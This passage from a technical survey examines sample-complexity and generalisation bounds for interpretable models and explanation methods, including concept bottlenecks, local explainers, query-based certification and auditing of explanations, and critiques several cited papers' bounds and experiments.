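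As printed, the theorem bounds the training loss of the learned network minus the expected loss of the best network. That difference is small for almost any class, because the learned network minimises the training loss. The corollary on sample complexity requires the learned network's expected loss in place of its training loss, so the left-hand side of the theorem is probably a misprint.

With 5 selected features out of 100 (K = 5, d = 100) and every other constant equal to 1, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after about a billion examples. Ledent and Liu nevertheless describe it as non-vacuous compared with standard bounds for networks. The bound is more informative about how the number of examples needed scales, which rises by about 10% when the total number of features increases from 100 to 10,000 and nearly doubles when the number selected increases from 5 to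 10.

One experiment with SparXnet used 1,000 observations in which the output depended on a single feature and the other two to five features were noise. SparXnet picked the right feature every time, with a mean squared test error of about 0.005. An ordinary network's error ranged from 0.03 to 0.42, though a few bad runs seem to account for the larger values. The experiment didn't vary the number of observations, so it doesn't test the predicted sample complexity.

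They also compared six methods on six real datasets by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. SparXnet beat an ordinary network on five of the six. They report that it ranked in the top three on every dataset, but it came fourth on heart disease. The comparison is also a good test of the rule of thumb about Rashomon sets. On four datasets, plain logistic regression beat XGBoost, a powerful method that combines many decision trees, or came within 0.005 of it. It trailed XGBoost by 0.07 on census income and 0.10 on credit risk. Simple, accurate models therefore seem to be common in data of this kind, but an analyst can't assume that one exists.

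#### Hybrids of a simple model and a black box

A *hybrid interpretable model* sends some inputs to a simple model and the rest to a complex one. Its *transparency* C is the share of inputs that the simple model handles. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, bound the probability that a hybrid trained on n examples has an error rate above ε. They assume that some hybrid makes no mistakes. If the learner also knows which inputs to send where, the bound is

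|H_c|·((1 − C)e^(−ε) + C)ⁿ + |H_s|·(C·e^(−ε) + 1 − C)ⁿ

plus two terms that matter only when C is close to 0 or 1. H_c is the complex class and H_s the simple one. The bound is lowest at an intermediate transparency, which Ferry and colleagues call a "sweet spot". It moves down as the complex class grows and up as the sample grows. They conclude that a hybrid at this point can potentially outperform the black box alone.

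The formula doesn't support that conclusion very well. For a fixed ε, its minimum is close to

C = ½ − ln(|H_c|/|H_s|)/(2nε)

so with enough data the best transparency is always about one half, whatever the task. The reason is that the proof requires each component to have an error rate below ε on its own inputs, even if it handles only a tiny share of them. At C = 0 the hybrid is simply the black box, for which a perfectly good bound exists, but the formula gives a value above 1.

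Ferry and colleagues use an example in which H_s contains about 3 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth three. If H_c is a thousand times larger and ε = δ = 0.05, their bound requires about 2,000 examples at the best transparency. Counting the pairs of a complex and a simple model gives a bound of about 1,900 examples, whatever the transparency. So their bound has a best transparency only because of how it was proved. The black box alone would need only about 1,050 examples.

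A hybrid does save data if giving a simple model part of the input space leaves the complex model with less to learn. In another of their examples, a complex model can colour each of 36 squares in one of two ways, which makes 2³⁶ possible classifiers. If a simple model takes over the middle 16 squares and colours them in blocks of four, 2²⁴ classifiers remain, and the number of training examples needed falls from about 560 to 390.

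Ferry and colleagues call the bound loose and advise trying several levels of transparency in practice. In their experiments, hybrid models matched the black box or did slightly better while handling part of the data transparently.

#### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* network first predicts a set of human concepts, such as a radiologist's findings on an X-ray, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, analyse a linear version. The network predicts the concepts as c = Bx and the output as y = ABx, and training data include the correct concepts. With N inputs, K concepts and M outputs, its expected error for large n is λ/n, where

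λ = K(M + N)/2

This is half the number of weights. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The predictions average over all plausible weights.

An ordinary linear network of the same shape can have a much smaller λ, because many different pairs of A and B give the same product. With 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, λ is 50 for the ordinary network and 505 for the bottleneck, so making the network interpretable multiplies the data requirement by about ten. A later paper, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2024), says that the bottleneck lowers generalisation performance, and proves that supplying only some of the concepts does at least as well as supplying all of them. When 4 of the 10 concepts are labelled, the paper's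 bound on λ is 252.

But the two networks have different tasks. The bottleneck's error includes its errors on the ten concepts, which the ordinary network doesn't predict. A fairer comparison is with a network that outputs both the concepts and the answer, without using the concepts as an intermediate step. By Hayashi and Sawada's formula, that network's λ is also 505 in this example. Similarly, most of the fall from 505 to 252 comes from having six fewer concepts to predict.

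When only the error on the answer matters, the concept labels should help, since they give the learner extra information about B. If the squares of the true weights from concepts to answer add up to 1, and all the noise has variance 1, standard large-sample theory gives an error of about 27.5/n for the bottleneck and 50/n for the ordinary network, so the bottleneck needs a little over half as many examples for the same error. Each example takes more labelling, however, because someone has to label ten concepts as well as the answer. The comparison also assumes that the answer depends on the inputs only through the chosen concepts. If it doesn't, the bottleneck has an approximation error that no amount of data removes.

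### Explanations as training information

#### Constraints on the explanation

Concept labels are one way to tell a learner why an answer is right. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such information. The learner receives n labelled examples, plus k inputs for which an expert has stated what the explanation should look like. For instance, the expert might require the slope for one feature to be larger than the slope for another. A penalty φ(h, x) measures how badly classifier h violates the requirement at input x, and is zero if h satisfies it.

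A class of classifiers is *EPAC learnable* ("explanation probably approximately correct") if, for any chosen tolerance and any probability below 1, a finite number of inputs is enough to bring the expected penalty within that tolerance of the lowest in the class, with that probability, whatever the distribution.

The learner then minimises the empirical risk among classifiers whose average penalty on the k inputs is at most τ. Write H_t for the classifiers with an expected penalty of at most t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

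error rate ≤ (lowest error rate in H_{τ−e}) + 2·Rad(H_{τ+e}) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

e = 2·Rad(G) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2k))

where G is the class of penalty functions and e allows for having checked the requirement on only k inputs. Without the constraint, the bound would contain the Rademacher complexity of the whole class H. A smaller τ shrinks the class and so reduces the number of labels needed, but if the expert is partly wrong, it may also exclude all the good classifiers.

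Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much less labelled data a linear classifier needs when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and an expert gives the direction of the weights to within an angle τ. For large d, the expert's information multiplies the Rademacher complexity by about sin τ. With 10,000 features and an angle of 5°, the complexity falls to 9% of its usual value, so about 130 times fewer labels give the same bound. With 100 features and the same angle, it falls to 25%, so about 16 times fewer labels are needed.

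One bound for two-layer ReLU networks applies when the network's gradient stays within τ of a known network's gradient almost everywhere. The gradient of such a network is constant within regions and jumps at the boundaries where units switch on. If a unit with a large weight had its boundary in the wrong place, the two networks' gradients would differ by a large amount between that boundary and the correct one. So every unit must either share its boundary with a unit of the known network or have a weight below about τ. The bound is better than the standard one when τ is less than two thirds of the average weight allowed per unit. This kind of explanation is very demanding, because knowing a function's gradient everywhere means knowing the function up to a constant.

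The general theorem also needs a fair number of explanations. With k = 150, δ = 0.05 and penalties between 0 and 1, e is at least 0.12. The tolerance τ must be at least e, or H_{τ−e} is empty and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Pukdee and colleagues used k = 150 with τ = 0 in their experiments on classifying YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, so the theorem doesn't cover those results. The explanations came from crude rules written by experts, such as checking for the word "delicious", and the constraint required the classifier's gradient to resemble the gradient of such a rule. Their method alternates between fitting the labels and moving towards a classifier that satisfies the constraint, using 500 unlabelled texts. It had the highest accuracy at most of the label counts they tried. In a simulation with two-layer networks, it had a clear advantage when labels were scarce, but with enough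 labels a method that ignored the explanations did just as well.

The framework also solves a problem in the theory of saliency maps. In Choi and Farnia's setting, a small explanation gap doesn't imply an accurate map, because nobody can compute the explanation error on the training inputs. Here the expert supplies the target, so the learner can reduce the penalty on the k inputs directly. If that penalty is small, a small gap implies that the penalty on new inputs is small too. The size of the gap depends on Rad(G). When the penalty is a distance between gradients, Choi and Farnia's theorems bound this kind of quantity.

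#### Explanation-preserving changes to graphs

In *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) study how to classify graphs, such as molecules described by their atoms and bonds. An explanation is a part of the graph that almost determines the label, such as a chemical group that makes a molecule mutagenic. The learner receives the explanation of every training graph. If a new graph contains one of these explanations, the learner gives it the label of the training graph that the explanation came from. Otherwise, it uses a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

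The *explanation-assisted VC dimension* is the largest number of graphs, all with different explanations, that the class can label in every possible way. If this number is d, Zheng and colleagues prove that the order of

(d·log²(d) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples suffices. The ordinary VC dimension can be far larger. In their example, every graph consists of a large ring plus either a triangle or a square, and the triangle or square determines the label. A class that contains every possible classifier has an infinite VC dimension, because there are infinitely many sizes of ring. But there are only two explanations, so d = 2, and one graph of each kind teaches the learner everything.

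The theorem requires almost perfect explanations. The probability that two graphs with the same explanation have different labels must be at most ε/32, which is about 0.16% for ε = 0.05.

Explanations can also be used to make extra training graphs by changing the edges outside them. Zheng and colleagues show that this can increase the amount of data needed. Suppose graphs in one class have n edges and contain a ring, graphs in the other have n + 1 edges and contain a star, and the classifier can only count edges. Ordinary training then needs only one example of each class. But adding or removing an edge produces graphs with n + 1 edges in the first class and n edges in the second, which contradict the original data. The learner now has to see every possible ring and star before it stops making mistakes.

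On an artificial dataset with known explanations, one type of graph network trained on only 4 original graphs reached about 75% accuracy. Adding extra graphs that resembled real ones raised this to over 90%. Extra graphs that looked unlike the originals mostly failed to help, and in one case lowered accuracy.

They also trained networks on 50 graphs from each of six real datasets. For one architecture, the extra graphs raised accuracy from 69% to 76% on a dataset of fluoride compounds, but on a set of proteins the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. They got the explanations by applying an explainer to a network they had already trained on the same data, so the learner received no outside information. The gains therefore show that the extra graphs are useful, but they don't measure how many labels a true explanation can replace.

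### Readable classifiers with unstable explanations

The results on restricted classes and supplied explanations bound a classifier's error rate. They do not contradict the bounds for saliency maps, which instead limit the distance between the classifier's explanation and a reference explanation.

The earlier example with two Gaussian classes shows that an explanation can take a lot of data to learn, yet reduce the need for data when an expert supplies it. The linear classifier in that example is about as readable as a classifier can be, but learning the direction of its weights accurately takes far more data than predicting well. If an expert supplied that direction to within 5°, the learner would have an error rate of about 16.0%, almost the best possible, without seeing any labels.

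A large Rashomon set can even make the explanation harder to determine. When many simple classifiers are about equally accurate, one of them is easy to find, but a new sample may well lead to a different one. Suppose that two short rules have error rates of 12% and 12.5%, use different features, and disagree on 10% of inputs. With 1,000 examples, the worse rule has the lower empirical risk about 31% of the time. Choosing it lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point but changes the whole explanation. With 10,000 examples, the worse rule has the lower empirical risk about 6% of the time. If 20% of the labels flip at random, this rises to 17%, although the same noise strengthens the case for choosing a simple rule.

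## Bounds for explainers fitted to a sample or to queries

An analyst can also get a readable model by fitting it to a trained network's outputs instead of to labels. Bounds for such explainers concern fidelity to that one network and don't limit how much the explanation would change if someone retrained the network on a new sample. The number of inputs needed depends mainly on whether the analyst can choose them or has to use a given sample.

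### Local models fitted to one sample

Many explainers fit a separate simple model around each input. LIME makes random variations of the input, runs the network on them and fits a linear function to the outputs. It can make as many variations as the available compute allows, so it doesn't run short of data. MAPLE fits all its local models to one sample of real data, which they can overfit, and gives more weight to the points near the input it is explaining.

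Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) bound this overfitting in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*. Their results are for regression with squared error, where the network f outputs a number between −B and B. The results would cover a classifier's probability for one class, but not its predicted label.

Write gₓ for the local model around x, and Nₓ for a distribution of points near x. The usual measure of local fit is *neighbourhood fidelity*:

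NF = E[(f(x′) − gₓ(x′))²], with x drawn from the data and x′ from Nₓ

Despite its name, this is an error, so lower values are better. Li and colleagues swap the roles of the two points and call the result *mirrored neighbourhood fidelity*:

MNF = E[(f(x) − gₓ′(x))²], with x and x′ drawn in the same way

Here the local model belongs to the nearby point x′ and has to predict the network's output at the real data point x. The swap matters because points near real data may look nothing like real data. In an example from Li and colleagues, the network computes x₁ − βx₁x₂², and x₂ is zero for all real data, so the output there is x₁. With β = 10, a linear model gives x₁ a weight of 1 when fitted to real data, but −9 when fitted to Gaussian noise around the origin.

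The mirrored measure also has a weakness, which is that models using different features can fit the real data equally well. If a third feature always equals x₁, a local model that uses only the third feature fits the real data perfectly, although the network ignores that feature. The bank that hid its use of gender relied on the same ambiguity.

### The disjointedness factor

The explanation gap is now the MNF on new data minus the MNF on the sample. As with explanations supplied by an expert, the analyst can compute the error on the sample and reduce it. For a network fixed before the m inputs are drawn, with probability at least 1 − δ, every explainer satisfies

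MNF on new data ≤ MNF on the sample + 8B·ln(m)·ρ·Rad + √(ln(1/δ)/m)

Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the class of local models, which is typically about 1/√m for linear functions. The *disjointedness factor* ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap:

ρ = ∫ √((1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ(x′)²) dx′

where pᵢ is the density of the neighbourhood around the i-th input. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ is 1. If no two of them overlap, ρ is √m.

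For values in between, Li and colleagues consider a simple case where every neighbourhood is uniform and covers a share 1/m^(1−k) of the data, with k between 0 and 1. Then ρ = √(m^(1−k)), and multiplying by 1/√m gives 1/√(m^k). Since m^k is the number of sample points in each neighbourhood, the bound scales as if each local model had been trained only on the points near it. With m = 10,000 and B = 1, the factor 8B·ln(m) is about 74, which gives the last column of the table.

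| Share of the data in each neighbourhood | Sample points in it | ρ | ρ/√m | Term in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (k = 0) | 1 | 100 | 1 | 74 |
| 1% (k = 0.5) | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| 100% (k = 1) | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Wide neighbourhoods generalise better but fit worse, because a linear function has to approximate the network over a larger region. At full overlap, the explainer is a single linear model of the whole network. Squared errors can't exceed 4 when outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is vacuous in the first two rows. It falls below 4 when each neighbourhood covers more than about 3.4% of the data.

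Part of the factor of 74 is avoidable. One step of the proof produces the square root of a sum that is at most ln(m) + 1, and Li and colleagues bound this square root by ln(m) + 1. Using √(ln(m) + 1) instead would lower the factor to about 26 and the term in the middle row to 2.6.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the explainer contains infinitely many local models, one for every possible x′. If it had only K separate local models, its complexity would grow like √(K/m), but this gives no useful bound when K is infinite. Li and colleagues fix x′ first, so there is only one local model to choose, and each sample point has a weight that depends on how likely x′ is in that point's neighbourhood.

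They next split the weighted sample into several samples with equal weights. For example, weights of 1, 2 and 4 on three points split into all three points with weight 1, the last two with weight 1, and the last one alone with weight 2. The ordinary Rademacher complexity of the local class applies to each of these samples. Adding the results for these samples and averaging over x′ gives ρ times that complexity, apart from the logarithm.

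ρ depends strongly on the number of features. With one feature spread evenly over its range, halving the width of the neighbourhoods halves the number of points in each and raises the complexity term by a factor of 1.4. With 20 independent features, halving the width in every direction leaves about a millionth as many points in each and raises the term by a factor of about 1,000, unless it first reaches its limit at ρ = √m.

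For images, the neighbourhoods hardly overlap. Two 32 × 32 colour images that typically differ by 0.2 in each pixel value are a Euclidean distance of about 11 apart. If each neighbourhood is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15 around an image, that distance is about 74 standard deviations. Li and colleagues accept that the bound is trivial in such cases.

### Tests on regression data

For data with fewer features, Li and colleagues trained networks on several regression datasets from the public UCI archive, after scaling every feature to have variance 1. They fitted linear explanations to half of the original test data and measured the MNF on the other half. The neighbourhoods were Gaussian, with widths ranging from the smallest distance between two examples to half the largest distance.

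At some widths ρ grew only like m^0.2, and the MNF had not yet risen sharply. The complexity term then shrinks like m^(−0.3), so halving it takes about ten times as many points, compared with four times for a single global model. At a fixed width, ρ should eventually stop growing, because adding points doesn't change the share of the data that each neighbourhood covers. Growth like m^0.2 therefore suggests these samples were still too sparse to fill the neighbourhoods.

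The MNF was higher on new data than on the sample, and in most of the plots this gap narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened, as the theorem predicts. The error on the sample rose steadily with width, but the error on new data fell over part of the range, so the narrowest neighbourhoods did not give the best explanations.

The theorem bounds an average over inputs, so it does not guarantee anything about a single explanation. It also assumes that the network and the neighbourhoods were chosen without using the sample. An analyst who reuses the network's training data has to add the capacity of the whole class of networks to the bound, which would make it vacuous again for a modern network. Existing methods such as MAPLE minimise an error closer to NF than to MNF, so the theorem applies to them only indirectly.

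Li and colleagues also use local explanations to bound the accuracy of the network itself. With high probability, every network f and every explainer satisfy

error of f on new data ≤ 4 × (error of f on the sample) + 2 × (MNF on new data) + 4 × (MNF on the sample) + 16B·(ln(m) + 1)·ρ·Rad

plus a small term for δ, where the errors of f are mean squared errors. No measure of the network's size appears. If simple functions can follow a network over wide neighbourhoods, it gets a good guarantee however many weights it has. This belongs with the results on interpretability reducing the data needed for accurate predictions. But it is a loose guarantee even with unlimited data, because of the factor of 4. A network with an error of 0.05 on the sample can't get a bound below 0.2.

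### Querying a fixed network

An analyst who can run the network on inputs of their choice has a much easier task. Suppose they want to know how often a short rule matches the network on a distribution of inputs they can sample from. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for the coin tosses, shows that 738 queries are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. That number does not depend on the size of the network, the number of pixels or the size of the training set.

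The 738 queries are enough only if the analyst chose the rule before running them. If the analyst uses the same queries to pick the best of a million rules, the finite-class bound requires about 3,500 queries. The analyst can also pick the rule by any method and then check it with 738 fresh queries.

Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, fit small decision diagrams to a network's outputs on random inputs, and sample enough inputs to guarantee a nearly optimal diagram. Their method returns a range of diagrams that trade size against accuracy. One test used a monitor that determines when a taxiing aeroplane can rely on its camera. The most accurate of three diagrams matched the monitor on 94% of the sampled inputs, a simpler one on 90%, and the simplest on 61%.

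In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply Hoeffding's inequality to explanations that select features, such as patches of an image. The network receives the selected patches, and the rest are masked. In one of their examples, LIME selects patches from which a network still recognises a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more patches changes the prediction to a coral reef. Jin and colleagues call an explanation stable if revealing a few more features rarely changes the prediction. This kind of stability concerns a single network and doesn't involve replacing training examples.

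Their *stability rate* is the share of all ways of revealing up to r more features that leave the prediction unchanged. In their image tests, each image has 196 patches and an explanation selects 49, which leaves about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three more. Testing 738 of these at random estimates the stability rate to within 0.05, with 95% confidence.

To rule out only a high rate of changes, 59 queries are enough. If none of 59 random additions changes the prediction, fewer than 5% of all additions do, again with 95% confidence. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, which strictly means that no addition changes the prediction. Yet up to about 26,000 of the 530,000 additions could still change it, and ruling out every exception for an arbitrary network would require trying all 530,000.

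An earlier certification method avoids this search by averaging the network's outputs over randomly masked inputs. It certifies only the averaged network, and only for a few extra features, at most two if the averaging keeps each feature with probability 0.25. Sampling has no such limit, and Jin and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for much larger additions. For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) gave more stable explanations than gradient methods. For a language model that classified tweets, the differences between methods were less clear.

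A method can easily achieve a high stability rate by selecting nearly all the features, because few are then left to reveal. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by making every method select a quarter of the features.

### Short explanations with a guarantee

Checking an explanation takes few queries, but finding a good one can be much harder. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study explanations that give non-zero weights to at most k yes-or-no features, where the weighted sum must equal the network's output at the input x. In one of their examples, a customer's loan rate of 8% is the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 points for a short credit history.

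Their measure of quality is the *relevance error*. For a classifier, this is the probability that the network gives a different label to a random input whose weighted sum is the same as that of x. Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks in the worst case, because it combines a search over sets of features with a count over exponentially many inputs. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the *fidelity error*, which is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the weighted sum and the network's output. They prove that

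relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

where σ controls how close the random inputs stay to x. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so all k features in the explanation keep theirs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. In that case the weighted sum equals its value at x, so inputs with the same sum as x make up at least this share of the distribution. On those inputs the two errors measure the same thing. The relevance error is thus an average over part of the distribution, and it can exceed the overall average only by the inverse of that part's share.

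With five features, the factor is 32 at σ = 0 (where all inputs are equally likely), 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The guarantee is tightest when the random inputs hardly differ from x. At σ = 3, each feature has only about a 5% chance of changing.

For 100 features, k = 5 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 2.9 million queries to guarantee that the fidelity error on the sample is at most 0.1 below the true error for every allowed explanation. Koriche and colleagues call this conservative and used far fewer in their experiments. Once a solver has found an explanation, an analyst can certify it with fewer queries by drawing random inputs, keeping those with the same weighted sum as x, and running the network only on these. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 such queries are enough to estimate the relevance error to within 0.1. This check doesn't show that the explanation is the best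 available, but a user may not need to know that.

In their tests, both algorithms consistently had lower relevance errors than LIME. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, because its weighted sum doesn't have to match the network's output at x.

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm that explains a network f's label for an input x by finding a small set of features. A random input that shares the values of these features with x gets the same label as x with probability at least 1 − ε. The algorithm finds such a set for a fraction 1 − δ of all inputs. The size of the set is bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and C(f), the average number of features needed to determine a label completely. The number of queries to f is also polynomial in these quantities, but depends on the total number of features as well.

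A classifier might read one feature and then, depending on its value, one of two others. Two features determine the label of each input, so C(f) is 2 even if the input has a million features. Blanc and colleagues point out that for some classifiers with C(f) = 2, the greedy search in Anchors, a popular method that also returns sets of features, selects nearly all the features.

Their algorithm treats the network as if a large decision tree approximated it, but builds only the branch that x follows. In a tree of depth 30, that branch has at most 30 steps, though the whole tree can have a billion leaves. At each step, the algorithm adds to its set the feature that most reduces the label's sensitivity to random changes in the features not yet chosen. It then checks the finished set with random queries.

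This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set for any particular one. The larger limitation is that "most inputs" counts all 2^d combinations of d yes-or-no features equally. If the features are black-or-white pixels, nearly all combinations look like random noise, so the algorithm could succeed on 95% of them and still fail on every photograph.

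### Auditing without choosing the inputs

Someone who doubts an explanation may not be able to query the model. For example, a group of rejected job applicants can pool their applications, the company's decisions and the explanations it gave them, but they can't invent new applicants. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many applicants the group needs to audit the explanations.

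An explanation here is a region around an input together with a simple classifier that should match the company's model in that region. An explanation fails if the two disagree on at least a share γ of the data in its region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that fail. How hard this is depends on λ, the smallest share of the data that any region contains.

Suppose every region contains one millionth of the data. Among 10,000 other applicants, the probability that at least one falls in a particular region is about 1%. Estimating the disagreement in that region to within 0.05 requires 738 applicants from it, and finding them would take a sample of about 738 million people. An analyst with query access could instead generate 738 inputs inside the region.

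Pooling weak evidence from many regions doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose explainer A is wrong on 10% of the data in every region, while explainer B is perfect in half of its regions and wrong on 20% of the data in the other half. With γ = 15%, none of A's explanations fail and half of B's do. If the auditor has only one extra applicant per region, the applicants contradict the explanations 10% of the time on average under either explainer, so the auditor can't tell A from B. Two applicants in the same region would help, because both contradict the explanation 1% of the time under A and 2% of the time under B.

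The proof by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg uses cases that remain indistinguishable until the auditor has on the order of 1/ε applicants in the same region, where ε is the accepted error. They conclude that for every auditing method and almost any data distribution, some model and explainer make the estimate wrong with probability at least one third, unless the number of applicants exceeds the order of

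1/(ε·λ^(1 − cε))

for some constant c. For small ε, this is nearly proportional to 1/λ. They also give an auditing method that uses half the applicants to test the explanations given to the other half. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) applicants, where ε₂ is the accepted error in the estimate and ε₁ the accepted relative error in γ. If γ and both tolerances are 0.1, this is about a million when each region contains 1% of the data, and about ten billion when it contains a millionth.

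The lower bound is much weaker. With λ = one millionth and tolerances of 0.01, the explicit constant in the appendix gives a bound that rules out only samples of up to about 130 applicants. The theorem's statement has an extra factor of 1/ε, which would raise this to about 13,000. The constant no longer matters for much smaller regions.

Regions can easily be that small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the middle sphere is one class and the inner and outer spheres are the other. Around any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation in a ball-shaped region either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all data. With 20 features, 3^(1−d) is less than one in a billion. With 50 features, λ = 3^(−49), and even the weaker version of the lower bound exceeds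 10^18 applicants.

They argue that saliency maps for photographs are at least as local, since nobody would expect the linear function behind one photograph's map to classify others. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Anchors explanations for tables with few columns cover larger regions and are easier to audit.

An auditor who only wants to estimate the average disagreement, without separating good explanations from bad ones, needs far fewer applicants. If every region contains a millionth of the data, 40,000 applicants form 1.6 billion ordered pairs, and in about 1,600 of these the second applicant falls in the first one's region, which is enough for a rough estimate. The number of applicants needed therefore grows like 1/√λ, not 1/λ. But explainers A and B have the same average disagreement, so this audit can't tell them apart. And with λ = 3^(−49), even 1/√λ is about 500 billion.

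Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Query access would remove the dependence on λ, but the auditor would have to generate realistic applicants inside each region. Otherwise the audit might measure how the model treats unrealistic applicants, the problem that led Li and colleagues to the mirrored measure. A company could also recognise artificial applicants and handle them differently.

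### Counting repeated explanations

Auditing from a sample is feasible when many people receive the same explanation. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) measure two properties in this setting. *Consistency* is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. *Sufficiency* is the probability that an input gets the same prediction as another whose explanation also applies to it. If a classifier labels one photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, sufficiency requires other photographs with zebras to get the same label, even if the explanation given for them is a baobab tree.

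To estimate consistency, an auditor takes each sampled input, finds the others with the same explanation, and computes the share that have the same prediction. An input with a unique explanation scores zero. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

4/n + (Σ p·e^(−(n−1)p))²

where the sum runs over all possible explanations and p is the share of inputs that receive each one. The second term comes from explanations that appear only once in the sample or not at all. It becomes small when n is a few times the number of different explanations.

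Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator on decision trees that explained themselves, so the true consistency was 1. A tree with 2,048 leaves, trained on census data to predict income, needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9. If all the leaves were equally common, the formula would require about 4,800 samples for a typical error of 0.1. This is unusually close agreement between a bound and an experiment. (A simpler corollary, which covers any distribution over the leaves, requires about 14 million.)

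The estimate fails when every explanation is unique. Dasgupta and colleagues compared four ways of explaining a classifier of film reviews. Highlighting the most heavily weighted word had an estimated consistency of 0.69, and always highlighting the first word had 0.37. Highlighting the entire review scored 0 because no two reviews were the same, although its true consistency is 1. They also prove that no estimator can solve this problem in general, because two explainers can give identical explanations on every finite sample while one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

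Rounding makes explanations repeat, but the estimated consistency then depends on how the scores are rounded. SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so SHAP's true consistency is also 1. On the census data, the estimate was 0.02 for the raw scores and 0.95 after coarse rounding. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left the estimate at 0, while keeping only the signs of the scores raised it to 0.33.

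Even a reliable estimate applies only to the population the sample came from. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.93) and SHAP in the other (0.89).

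## Experiments that retrain networks on different samples

The guarantees for fitted explainers hold for one fixed network. To find out how much explanations depend on the training sample, researchers must retrain the network on other data. In the usual design, they split a dataset into disjoint subsets, train one network on each, and compute each network's explanations for the same test images. The similarity between two networks' explanations is their *agreement*. Measuring it doesn't require knowing f* or any correct explanation.

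The result depends a lot on the measure used to compare the maps. *Rank correlation* orders the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two orders. *SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps window by window, and equals 1 for identical maps. *Top-pixel overlap* compares only the highest-scoring pixels. Some experiments use the plain distance between maps, which also falls when the scores in the maps get smaller in magnitude.

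### Smaller training sets

Choi and Farnia trained networks on subsets containing 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of three image collections: CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 (about 30,000 photographs in 256 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes with 500 training images each). The smallest TinyImageNet subset has only 31 images per class. They report these rank correlations for integrated gradients:

| Images and network | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
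|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

They tried five network designs on the three collections, and in all 15 combinations the correlation is lower at 6.25% than at 50%. (One set of numbers is probably a copying mistake, because the EfficientNet results for TinyImageNet match another network's results for Caltech-256 exactly, including the margins of error.)

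The direction of the trend is clear, but its meaning is uncertain because the table compares the two networks' maps only indirectly. Choi and Farnia used one network, the attacker, to compute a small change to the image, designed to shift the centre of a saliency map. They then compared a second network's map before and after this change. They reason that if the two networks have similar maps, the change should have little effect on the second network's map.

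This reasoning seems backwards. If the two networks were identical, a change that moved the attacker's map would move the second network's map just as far, and the correlation would be low. The higher correlations at 50% may instead mean that networks trained on more data have maps that are less sensitive to small changes in the image.

The trend is also much flatter than estimation error alone would produce. Suppose that two networks' maps differ only because each has a limited sample, and that a map's squared error shrinks like 1/n, as in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes. Then r/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the maps, should grow in proportion to n. Between the smallest and the largest CIFAR-10 subset, n grows by a factor of 8, but for the ResNet r/(1 − r) grows only from 0.39 to 0.59, a factor of 1.5. At that pace, a correlation of 0.9 would take more than 20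 billion images, though this extrapolates much too far to be a forecast. The slow growth suggests that the table measures something other than estimation error, or that the maps contain a lot of noise that extra data hardly removes.

In a second experiment, Choi and Farnia compared the networks directly by plotting the correlation between two networks' maps alongside the correlation between their predicted probabilities, both normalised. As the subsets shrank, the correlation between maps fell faster on all three collections. This is better evidence that explanations need more data than predictions do, although a correlation over thousands of pixels isn't on the same scale as one over ten class probabilities.

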